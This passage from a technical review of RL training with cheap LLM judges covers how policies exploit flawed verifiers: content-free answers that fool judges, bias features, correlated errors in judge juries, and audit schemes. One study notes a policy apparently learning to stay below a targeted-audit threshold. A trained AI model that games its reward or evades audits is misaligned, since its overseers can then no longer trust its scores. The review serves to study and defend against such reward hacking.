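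Exposure predicts only which pattern the policy adopts first. In three of the six runs, the policy later switched to the other pattern, whose exposure had been only 0.89 to 1.46. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, the group's average reward approaches that pattern's acceptance rate. A pattern that the judge accepts more often then earns a positive advantage.

Fixing one flaw may therefore delay exploitation only briefly. Lyu and colleagues repeated the training in two runs with a rule that rejected the first pattern the policy had exploited. The policy found another pattern only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

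### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

Hard problems were those the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, and easy problems were those it solved five to seven times. In 7 of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problems, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. The reverse never happened, even though some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4 on the easy problems.

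A possible explanation is that GRPO gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when the judge rejects most of its group. Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted content-free answer therefore had an advantage of roughly 1.7 to 2.0 on a hard problem, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 on an easy one.

Training reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the other answers in its group, so rejections matter as well. A pattern with a 63% acceptance rate meets this condition when the group's average is 21%, but not when it is 64%. When Lyu and colleagues added this comparison to the exposure score, its AUROC rose from 0.974 to 0.993.

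The hard and easy problems also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. If it does, avoiding hard problems is a poor fix, because the policy has the most left to learn from them.

### What a sample of 200 answers can miss

In the main runs, no policy exploited a pattern whose exposure was below 1.92. An exposure of 1.92 means 1.92 wrongly accepted answers in 256, or 0.75%. Suppose a team draws 200 random answers from the starting policy and compares its cheap judge with a stronger judge that rejects the pattern. The sample contains 200 × 0.0075 = 1.5 such answers on average, and the probability that it contains none is

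(1 − 0.0075)^200 ≈ 22%.

The two judges could then agree on all 200 answers and still differ on the pattern that training later amplifies. Even when the sample contains the pattern, the team may not notice it. In about 81% of samples, the pattern causes at most two disagreements, which leaves agreement at 99% or higher if the judges agree on everything else.

The same calculation gives a general bound. If two judges agree on all *n* answers, the 95% upper bound *p* on their disagreement rate satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons whose operations have so far had no complications.

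| Answers with no disagreement | True rate could be as high as | Disagreements per 256 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 7.7 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| 400 | 0.75% | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.8 |
| 2,500 | 0.12% | 0.3 |

A perfect result on 200 answers therefore doesn't rule out a problem, because the exposure could still be twice the lowest level that led to exploitation in the main runs. Ruling out the pattern that took over from a starting exposure of 0.89 would require about 860 answers. The bound also applies only to answers from the policy that the team is about to train.

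Measuring the two parts of exposure separately is more efficient. A team can give the judge a suspicious answer without waiting for the policy to write it, and can count how often the policy writes it without calling a judge. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers for this count, about 5% of the number in one training run. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 answers, then by the same rule its frequency is below 0.075% and its exposure is below about 0.19. Measuring the parts separately works only for patterns someone thought to test.

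The training run may not reveal the errors that a sample missed. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that a record of the prompts, answers, verdicts and updates can't show whether a judge has accepted wrong answers, because the record would be identical if all the accepted answers were right. Detecting the errors requires outside information about correctness. Reading a few answers is enough to detect content-free ones, and a sudden drop in answer length is a good reason to look.

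### Policies that nobody seeded

The control runs are the main evidence that these flaws may not matter in practice. Lyu and colleagues trained three unseeded policies against Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, their most vulnerable judge, and none exploited it within 300 steps. Another unseeded policy, trained against the fine-tuned judge, wrote only five content-free answers out of 76,800 and didn't exploit its judge either. If the fitted curve held at an exposure of 0.03, exploitation would begin only after about 10,000 steps, though that is far outside the range of the data.

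However, the policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and the runs were short. Huang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter policy began exploiting the fine-tuned judge without seeding, at about step 450. By then it had written about 3.7 million answers (eight to each of 1,024 prompts per step), 48 times as many as in one of Lyu and colleagues' runs. It learned to answer with a single symbol or a long string of gibberish. Zhao and colleagues' policy also found its content-free answers without seeding.

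These differences make it unwise to treat 1.92 as a general safety limit. In a larger batch, a rare pattern has more chances to appear, but each answer has less influence on the update. In 325 coding runs, *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that some policies with a higher starting rate of hacking took longer to reach the point where half their answers were hacks. The learning rate and the order of the prompts also affected the timing, and sampling more answers per prompt made hacking take over sooner. Exposure is therefore more useful for comparing patterns within one training setup than for comparing different setups.

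### Errors that work on many prompts

Content-free answers may be especially dangerous because the same one can fool a judge on many problems. Li, Pandey and Chen isolated this effect in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), using a toy model with about 100,000 parameters trained on 64 multiplication problems. Their checker accepted exactly one wrong answer per problem, so its false-accept rate stayed the same. They varied only how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer.

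With GRPO, the fraction of rewarded answers that were wrong fell by about 10 percentage points when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, but rose by about 66 points when all the problems had the same one. All the problems train the same model parameters, so when the checker accepts an answer on one problem, that answer becomes more likely on the others, and when the checker rejects it, it becomes less likely.

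Li and colleagues then compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors from the checker. Removing the shared error led to higher true accuracy than removing the scattered ones, by 8 points at one learning rate and 38 at another. The two repaired checkers would have the same agreement rate. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) likewise found that overall error rates poorly predict how training will go when the errors are systematic.

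### Which biases a policy discovers early

On open-ended tasks, a flawed judge may give extra credit for some feature of an otherwise normal answer. Wang and colleagues, who describe a judge's score as true reward plus bias plus noise, built a test environment called CHERRL to study such biases. It gives a rubric judge a known bias by adding 0.5 to the score of any answer with a chosen feature, such as certain words, good wishes to the reader, self-praise or a particular format.

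They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and medical prompts, with one bias per run. The policy exploited the bias in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. For the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, they computed an odds ratio, which is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer has it.

| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins |
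|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Good wishes | 1.02 | step 68 |
| Medical | Certain words | 0.91 | step 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | step 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | step 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 |

For both kinds of prompt, the policy discovered a bias sooner when its feature had a higher odds ratio. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such features along with good answers. None of the ratios is far above 1, so the clearest finding is that policies are slow to discover features that mostly accompany poor answers.

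The policy never exploited the bonus for good wishes on instruction-following prompts or the bonus for format on medical prompts. Wang and colleagues think its responses included these features too rarely for training to find the bonuses, which would fit Lyu and colleagues' results. Longer runs might have found both.

The biases that a policy finds early may also be the hardest to detect by comparing judges. If a feature appears mostly in poor answers, a judge that rewards it will give high scores to answers that a stronger judge marks down, which lowers agreement. If the feature is just as common in good answers as in poor ones, the bonus often goes to answers that both judges already score highly. For two equally frequent features, agreement would then be higher for the bias that the policy is likely to exploit first.

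## Twelve verdicts that changed a whole category of answers

A judge can also do harm by rejecting good answers, if its rejections are concentrated on one kind of question. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied this in 814 training runs. The policies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, were trained to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". The graders included an answer key, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, five open-weight judges of 8 to 13 billion parameters, and a majority vote of the policy's own answers. In one comparison, two graders differed on twelve of 750 training questions, but Llama refused 5% of the questions in one category when trained with one grader and 90% when trained with the other.

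### Why a judge has to be strict to teach abstention

The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer, and 0.5 for "I don't know". With a perfect grader, answering earns a higher average reward than "I don't know" only when the policy is right more than half the time. Each run used GRPO for 120 steps, with 32 questions per step and eight answers per question.

The open-weight judges read the question and the answer and returned a probability that the answer was correct. If a judge rejects a share *r* of right answers and accepts a share *f* of wrong ones, an answer that is right with probability *p* earns on average

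p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

The table applies this formula to the Qwen3.5-9B judge's error rates on Llama's answers to PopQA, a set of trivia questions. Yue and Vance raised the judge's cut-off until it accepted as many answers as the answer key did, then about half of them, and then about 35%.

| Setting | Probability needed for acceptance | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Answering pays if the policy is right |
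|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 | 13% | 49% | more than 3% of the time |
| Matched to the answer key | 0.80 | 26% | 18% | more than 57% |
| 50% cut | 0.94 | 42% | 6% | more than 85% |
| 35% cut | 0.98 | 56% | 2% | never, on average |

At the default setting, almost any guess scores better than abstaining, and Llama learned to answer 99% of new questions. The reason for making the judge stricter is that Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

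The 35% cut also makes the judge reject many right answers. About 83% of Llama's answers were right, so any judge that accepts so few must reject more than half of the right ones. Even an answer that is certainly right then scores only 0.44 on average, less than abstaining. The policy gains by answering only where the judge accepts more often than usual, so it matters a great deal which right answers the judge rejects.

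### Eleven rejected capitals

Seventeen of the 750 PopQA training questions asked for the capital of a former state, and Llama answered twelve of them correctly. At the 35% cut, the Qwen3.5-9B judge rejected eleven of those twelve answers because they fell below the cut-off of a 98% probability of being correct, not because it judged them to be wrong. It gave "Rome", for the Roman Republic, a 96% probability.

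Yue and Vance then asked Llama for the capitals of 270 other former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, it had correctly named 187 of the former-state capitals and all 65 present-day ones. After training, it refused to answer 98% of those 187 questions, including the ones about the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia, but only 1% of the questions about present-day states. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the trained model still gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

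The policies treated former and present-day states more differently than their judges did. At the 35% cut, four of the open-weight judges accepted 13% to 45% of right answers about former states and 54% to 92% of those about present-day states. Llama policies trained against these judges refused 89% to 98% of questions about former states and 1% to 6% of those about present-day states. The reward for abstaining probably explains much of this, because its value, 0.5, lies between the two ranges of acceptance rates. The policies even refused most of the questions about former-state capitals for which their own judge would have accepted the right answer, so counting the judge's errors on a sample would have understated the loss of right answers.

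### Changing only the twelve verdicts

To test whether the twelve training answers were responsible, Yue and Vance copied the rejections of another judge, Mistral-Nemo at its 35% cut, into a fixed grader. They then set the grader's verdicts on those twelve answers by hand and left the others unchanged.

| Of the twelve answers, rejected | Unseen former-state capitals refused: Llama | Unseen former-state capitals refused: Qwen |
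|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure averages two runs. Llama's 31% comes from runs at 9% and 54%, so a strict grader can make a model lose part of the category even if the grader accepts all twelve.

The experiment's second version used a more lenient grader, copied from the Qwen3.5-9B judge at the setting matched to the answer key. Three Llama policies refused 0%, 1% and 13% of the questions about former-state capitals when the grader accepted the twelve answers, and three others refused 79%, 93% and 100% when it rejected them.

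These two graders disagreed on 12 of 750 questions, so their raw agreement is 98.4%. Kappa is still 0.96 on the 646 questions for which Llama had a right answer, of which one grader rejected 186 and the other 198. If one were the stronger judge and the other its cheap replacement, any team would call the replacement excellent.

A sample could miss the rare patterns that Lyu and colleagues studied, but it would usually include some of these errors. A random sample of 200 training questions would contain about three of the twelve, and three disagreements would still leave agreement at 98.5%. Comparing each grader with the answer key would not help much either, because their rates of agreement with it on the 646 questions are close, at 71% and 69%.

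#### Why a few errors of one kind outweigh many scattered ones

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured how errors in the reward change the direction of a training update. They used mathematics problems and calculated the cosine between the update from each faulty reward and the update from the answer key. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point the same way on average, and 0 means they are unrelated.

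When they flipped 20% of the verdicts at random, the cosine stayed at 1 within the margin of error. When they flipped the same share by a rule that rejected the longest right answers and accepted the shortest wrong ones, the cosine fell to 0.29. When the rule flipped about 31%, the resulting update pointed slightly away from the answer key's update. Random errors mostly cancel across a batch. If each verdict is flipped with probability ε, the expected update shrinks to 1 − 2ε times its original size but keeps its direction.

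Yue and Vance found the same contrast in trained policies. Rejecting 80% of the correct answers to certain types of question raised the refusal rate on new questions of those types by 39 percentage points. Rejecting answers to a random half of the questions of every type had almost no effect on new questions similar to those whose answers were rejected.

### What the usual checks miss

In the lenient experiment, the policies that had stopped answering questions in the category abstained on 6% of new PopQA questions, while the others abstained on 8%. They scored 71.4 out of 100 against the answer key, and the others scored 74.1. That gap is smaller than the spread among the three better runs, which scored from 72.0 to 75.4. The regular test of 750 questions contained only 11 former-state capitals that Llama knew. Each refusal loses half a point of reward, so refusing all 11 lowers the score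 by 0.7 points on the 100-point scale.

At the 35% cut, Llama refused 61% of new questions, so a team would notice the abstention and might reasonably blame strictness alone. An equally strict grader that placed its rejections at random caused about the same total loss, with 26.6 refusals of known answers per 100 new questions compared with 25.5 for the judges. The judges mainly changed which questions the policy refused.

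The effect extended beyond former-state capitals. On new questions of the form "In what country is X?", Llama policies trained at the 35% cut refused 83% of the answers Llama had been sure of. Policies trained with random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

Yue and Vance recommend counting a judge's rejections by kind of question before training, using answers that the policy gives consistently. The count is useful only if the kinds are well chosen. Of ten kinds of question, those about capitals had the lowest rejection rate, 18%, because most concerned familiar countries. But on new questions, where more of the places were obscure or no longer existed, capitals had the largest excess loss.

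### A jury of judges with the same fault

As a precaution, Yue and Vance combined the five open-weight judges into a jury that accepted an answer if at least three of them did. The jury separated right answers from wrong ones better than any of its members, with an AUC of 0.90 on Llama's answers, compared with 0.82 to 0.87 for single judges. But when they made it strict enough to accept only 35% of answers, it rejected ten of Llama's twelve former-state answers, and Llama policies trained with it refused 95% of the known capitals. The corresponding figure for Qwen was 85%.

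The judges largely rejected the same right answers. When one judge rejected a right answer on PopQA, at least two of three others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. Judges this strict would overlap somewhat by chance, but if they had rejected right answers independently at the same rates, the figure would have been about 45% to 64%.

Sun and colleagues found similar overlap among computer-use judges, and two other studies estimate how much it reduces the value of a panel. Both use the formula

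effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. People also disagreed about many of these items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

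In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that more accurate judges can share more of their errors. Three frontier models from different companies were each right on 91% to 93% of preference comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between the errors of frontier judges and those of small open-weight judges was only 0.07.

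Agreement between a small judge and a frontier one is therefore better evidence than agreement among small judges, at least on that benchmark. The results on capitals fit this pattern. Checking the Qwen3.5-9B judge against the other open-weight judges would have confirmed its rejections. Comparing its verdicts on capitals with Sonnet's would probably have exposed the fault, because Sonnet, at its default setting, produced no refusals of known capitals in any of six runs.

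The jury might still have helped at a looser setting. When it accepted as many wrong answers as the single judges did at their 50% cuts, it rejected two of Qwen's twelve former-state answers and four of Llama's, while the single judges rejected four to eight. Yue and Vance did not train against this looser jury.

### How little of a strong judge's knowledge carries over

The same runs contain good news for teams that can't afford a strong judge. The table shows the reward on new questions, recomputed using the ground truth and averaged over both policies and three question sets.

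| Grader in training | Average reward (0–100) | Former-state capitals refused: Qwen | Former-state capitals refused: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 66.7 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Answer key | 70.1 | 0% | 2% |
| Policy's own vote | 69.9 | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, default | 66.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 50% cut | 68.3 | 15% | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 35% cut | 66.0 | 82% | 98% |

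For the vote, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers from the untrained policy for each training question. If at least 20 gave the same answer, that answer became the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. The vote takes 24,000 short answers for 750 questions, while a judge in the training loop may have to score up to 30,720 answers.

The vote did so well because training with the better graders transferred little of their knowledge to new questions. Training on the vote also changed some answers, for better and for worse, even though the vote contained no outside knowledge. Compared with training on the vote, training on the answer key corrected a net 0.4 more answers per hundred questions, training with Sonnet 0.8 more, and training with a judge that could see the reference answer 1.2 more. The stronger graders also did not clearly improve the choice of when to abstain. The untrained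 policy did about as well when it sampled 32 answers per question and abstained where those answers agreed least. Yue and Vance explain that a reward can only select among answers the policy already gives, and that the grader is not there to help with new questions.

Mistaken acceptances also mostly failed to carry over to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. Getting a judge to accept the wrong capital city helps a policy on one question, whereas the content-free answers in Zhao and colleagues' tests could fool a judge on many.

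#### How general the result is

On NQ-open, one of the three sets, the answer key rejected 37% to 39% of right answers because their wording didn't match the reference. Llama ended up below its untrained score on that set, and four of six Qwen runs learned to answer "I don't know" to every question. On the other two sets, the policy's own vote averaged 1.2 points below the answer key. Across all three sets, Sonnet beat the vote by 2.0 points.

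Most of that 1.2-point shortfall comes from one case, Qwen on the TriviaQA questions. There the policy was so overconfident that 29 of its 32 samples had to agree before its answer was right half the time. The vote required only 20 to agree, so it rewarded many wrong answers, and the policy scored 3.4 points below the one trained with the answer key. Raising the requirement to 27 closed the gap, but a team needs labelled questions to know to raise it. Estimates of the right level from 100 labelled questions ranged from 15 to 31 in this case. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a wrong majority usually can't be identified without outside supervision.

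The recipe may also have limited what the policies could learn. Yue and Vance used 750 questions per run and a fairly strong KL penalty. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same two models and Qwen3-8B on 5,000 to 10,000 questions, with written reasoning and a much weaker penalty. They rewarded only correctness, and accuracy on new questions rose by 2.4 to 5.9 points. They did not compare this with training on the policy's own vote, so the grader's knowledge may account for only part of the gain. They still agree with Yue and Vance that a policy trained to abstain chooses which questions to refuse no better than a good confidence check applied afterwards.

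In mathematics, the answer key kept a clearer advantage. Wilson and colleagues found that 20 steps of training on the policy's own vote raised the accuracy of its majority answers from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on the answer key raised it to 84.5%. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that rewards based on a policy's own agreement or confidence tend to improve the policy at first and then make it worse. They also note that voting is impossible on many general tasks.

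No one has tested whether a category can disappear in the same way on open-ended tasks. Yue and Vance tried once, using harmless and harmful requests that a policy could answer or refuse. They trained no policy on the task because the judges' rejections of harmless answers did not concentrate in any of the ten categories. They did find that preferences about form carry over readily. When a grader accepted long wrong answers, the policy wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A judge of essays or medical advice scores form as well as facts, so a policy may pick up more from it than these policies did from a judge of trivia.

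## Using a few calls to the stronger judge during training

A team that can't afford to run a strong judge on every answer can often afford to run it on a small share of them. The cheap judge still supplies most or all of the reward, and the team decides where the strong judge's calls would be most useful. The team can use them to evaluate the policy at intervals, to replace some of the cheap judge's rewards, or to settle cases where the cheap judge has low confidence.

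### Scoring checkpoints with both judges

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini judging every answer against a rubric. Every 20 steps, the model answered a fixed set of test questions, and both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers. Sonnet costs at least 20 times as much per token, so the team used it only for these checks. The medical test had 1,000 questions, and Sonnet graded each answer against its whole rubric in one call, so 600 steps of training took about 30,000 Sonnet calls.

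With the 8B policy in medicine, the scores from both judges rose at first. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, Sonnet's score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and had fallen to about 46% by step 600.

At that point, the judges agreed on only about 56% of the criteria in each field. In almost all the disagreements, GPT-4o-mini accepted a criterion that Sonnet did not. In medicine, GPT-4o-mini alone accepted 41.5% of the criteria, and Sonnet alone accepted 2.5%.

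The change in the gap is better evidence of reward hacking than the size of the gap. If GPT-4o-mini were simply more lenient by a fixed amount, the two curves would stay the same distance apart. The curves could also diverge if Sonnet judged a new style of answer more harshly, but the answers point to hacking. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and in science every one ran to the length limit.

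The simplest way to use such checks is to keep the checkpoint that the strong judge scores highest. In the science run, this would have kept a policy that scored 67.5% instead of one that scored 46%. The highest of 30 scores is probably high partly by luck, so a team should score the chosen checkpoint again on new questions.

#### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues also proposed a change to the reward that needs no extra judge calls. At each step, the code drops a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria, keeps at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. A policy that uses a template to satisfy "well organized" gets credit for the template only on steps that keep that criterion.

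Suppose an answer leads its group by 5 points of rubric weight, and the code drops each criterion with probability one half. The expected lead falls to 2.5 points, however many criteria contribute to it. If the lead comes from a single criterion, it becomes either 5 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2.5. If it comes from five criteria worth one point each, the standard deviation is only 1.1. Dropout therefore adds the most noise to the rewards of answers whose lead depends on one criterion, which may slow the learning of shortcuts. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

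The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600 for the 8B policies.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: Sonnet's score | Medicine: criteria only GPT-4o-mini credits | Science: Sonnet's score | Science: criteria only GPT-4o-mini credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

The gain in science is substantial, but the gain in medicine may be noise. In medicine, the 4B policy averaged 26.2% and 23.1% in two runs with 50% dropout, and 23.2% in the run without dropout.

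Dropout also slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the run with 50% dropout still lost 16.4 points after its peak, and its late average was 10 points below the best checkpoint of the run without dropout. A team that stops at the right checkpoint therefore gains more than one that adds dropout and keeps training.

### Audits that change the reward

Scoring checkpoints with the stronger judge doesn't change the reward, but in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), the stronger judge's scores enter the reward through audits. Both judges were reward models, which output a score without a written verdict. The policy and the weaker judge each had 1.7 billion parameters, and the stronger judge was the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. Wang, Du and colleagues put the scores on a common scale and used "rent" to mean the amount by which the weaker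 judge's score exceeded the stronger judge's.

The code audits each answer with probability *p*. An answer that escapes the audit receives the cheap score, and an audited one receives

reward = stronger score − F × max(0, rent − τ),

where *F* sets the size of the fine and τ is a tolerance that 10% of the starting policy's answers exceed. For example, an answer with a cheap score of 2 and a stronger score of 0.5 has a rent of 1.5. If τ were 0.5, an audit with *F* = 5 would cut its reward from 2 to −4.5, and one with *F* = 50 would cut it to −49.5.

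The team kept *p* × *F* at 1 to compare frequent mild audits with rare severe ones. Each run had 600 steps of 512 answers, or 307,200 in all. Two separate judge models then compared the final policy's answers with the starting policy's. In the table, unmatched gain is the share of the rise in the weaker judge's score that the stronger judge's score did not match.

| Answers audited | Calls to the stronger judge | Win rate over the starting policy | Unmatched gain |
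|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2%, F = 50 | 6,100 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5%, F = 20 | 15,400 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20%, F = 5 | 61,400 | 71.4% | 11% |
| Targeted (8.2%), F = 20 | 25,200 | 73.1% | 5% |
| All, no fine | 307,200 | 75.7% | −26% |

Auditing 5% of answers produced nearly half the improvement from using the stronger judge on every answer. Auditing 2% hardly raised the win rate, although it halved the unmatched gain. A judge's scores are no longer an independent measure of the policy once they enter the reward, so a team that looked only at the auditing judge's scores would have thought the rare audits worked well.

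The penalties also mattered. When 5% audits replaced the weaker judge's score with the stronger judge's but imposed no penalty, the win rate was only 68.0%.

Rare severe audits may have done badly because a few extreme rewards dominated the updates. The lowest advantage was −28.7 with 2% audits and −7.5 with 20% audits. Unlike GRPO, these runs did not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, that division keeps every advantage at or above −2.65, so a huge penalty would mostly shrink the differences between the other seven answers' advantages. The best balance between audit frequency and severity could therefore differ under GRPO.

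The targeted audits checked answers that the cheap model scored much higher than a second cheap model from another family did. The threshold for this gap selected 5% of answers at first, but the share grew to 8.2% as the policy changed. Per thousand calls, targeted and random audits raised the win rate by about the same amount. Under targeted audits, about 3.7% more answers than expected fell just below the threshold, which could mean that the policy was learning to avoid audits. This difference from random audits could be chance, but random audits have the advantage of no threshold for a policy to learn.

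### Sending only the uncertain cases

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, argues that a judge weaker than the system it oversees must be able to identify when it needs further guidance. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* applied this idea in training. Its weaker judge was an 8-billion-parameter model that compared two answers and estimated how far the pair was from its training data. If the distance exceeded a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 made the comparison instead. The training code then combined the comparisons into an advantage for each answer.

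The table shows the accuracy on two tests with known preferences, compared with sending the same number of pairs at random.

| Test | Pairs sent to R1 | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
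| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending 42.5% of pairs to R1 gained 4.3 of the possible 5 points. This took 55% as long as sending every pair, partly because R1 was slower on uncertain pairs.

The benefit to the trained policies is less clear. Sending 21,363 uncertain pairs (18.3%) to R1 gave a win rate of 29.8% on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 28.1% for the cheap judge alone. But sending 6.4% of pairs at random gave 26.5%, worse than sending none, so differences of a point or two may be noise. The study did not train a policy with R1 judging every pair, so we don't know how much of the possible improvement routing captured.

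Newer judges make routing look more attractive, at least on fixed samples. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used the classifier Jev and sent its uncertain verdicts to GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 new pairs, the system sent 31% of cases to GPT-6, cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone and was 0.9 points more accurate. On two harder sets, it had to send 74% of cases to GPT-6 to match GPT-6's accuracy, which saved only a quarter of the fee.

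#### Confident errors

Routing can't correct the cheap judge's confident errors, because those cases never reach the strong judge. In training, a policy could learn to write answers that produce such errors. Results from Li, Miao and colleagues suggest that more elaborate writing might be one way to do this. Jev's confident verdicts were wrong 1.5% of the time when the better of two answers was the more elaborately written one, and 7.9% of the time when the worse answer was.

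On free-form answers without a reference text, Jev was right only 53.5% of the time but had an average confidence of 0.91, and it was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. GPT-5.4 was right only 56.0% of the time, so sending it these cases would have helped little.

The right threshold also depends on the sample. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a threshold chosen on a slightly easier sample sent only 16% of cases to the stronger judge and left accuracy 17 points below that judge's. Thresholds from other benchmarks sent from 33% to 100% of cases. A threshold chosen before training could similarly become outdated as the policy's answers change.

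The choice of uncertainty measure also matters. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* found that routing by the margin between a judge's scores captured 5% of the possible gain, while routing by a confidence interval requested from the judge captured 26%.

Some evidence suggests that a judge's confidence can stay reliable during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small policy on mathematics against a judge built by their company, FuturixAI, and compared the judge's probabilities with the answer key on all 25,600 training answers. Throughout the 100 steps, the average probability stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy. On problems that the policy mostly failed, however, the judge gave an average probability of 28% when only 17% of answers were correct. It had been calibrated on labels from problems of mixed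 difficulty.

A team that uses routing can check for this problem by also sending a random sample of the confident verdicts to the strong judge.

### How to spend 1,500 calls

A training run of 300 steps with 256 answers per step needs 76,800 judgements from the cheap judge. Suppose the team can also afford 1,500 calls to a stronger judge, about 2% as many. If each of these calls costs 20 times as much as a call to the cheap judge, they add 39% to the cost of judging. The team could use them to compare the judges on 1,500 answers before training, or on 100 answers at each of 15 checkpoints spaced 20 steps apart.

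| | 1,500 answers before training | 100 answers at one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of error if agreement is 85% | ±1.8 points | ±7 points |
| Possible disagreement rate after a perfect result | up to 0.2% | up to 3% |
| Chance of including a flaw found in 1 answer in 500 | 95% | 18% |

The single large sample is better for choosing between judges and for finding rare flaws that the starting policy already triggers. But if training raises the share of answers that trigger one such flaw from 0.1% to 30%, the large sample would contain only one or two examples, which the team could easily dismiss. A sample of 100 taken after the flaw has spread would contain about 30.

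The later samples directly test the argument's third premise, which is that the original sample resembles what the policy will produce throughout training. At step 200, a team can sample the answers the policy is producing and check whether the judges still agree.

Each check covers only the current policy, and the run produces another 5,120 answers before the next check. In the school mathematics runs, policies began to fool their judges between steps 13 and 49, so evenly spaced checks may start too late. A team could check more often at first and less often once agreement has been stable for a while.

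Samples of 100 are also too small to detect small, gradual changes reliably. If the share of answers that only the cheap judge accepts rose steadily from 10% to 20% over the run, the trend across the 15 samples would be more than three standard errors from zero. If it rose only to 15%, the trend would be less than two standard errors from zero. Testing every checkpoint separately at the usual 5% level would raise at least one false alarm in about 54% of runs in which nothing changed, so a team that sees a sudden drop in agreement should check another 100 answers before it stops the run.

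The team can learn more from the same number of calls by choosing which answers to send. If it uses the same prompts each time, differences between checks won't come from different prompts. With eight answers for each of 12 prompts, it can test whether the judges rank answers to the same prompt the same way, which GRPO depends on, but it learns less about overall agreement than it would from 96 answers to different prompts. To look for false accepts, the team can sample only answers that the cheaper judge accepted.

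A reasonable compromise is to make 300 calls to the stronger judge before training and 80 at each checkpoint. An exposure audit can cover known rare flaws before the run, and developers can track the self-internalization gap between checkpoints without calling any judge.

### Errors that both judges make

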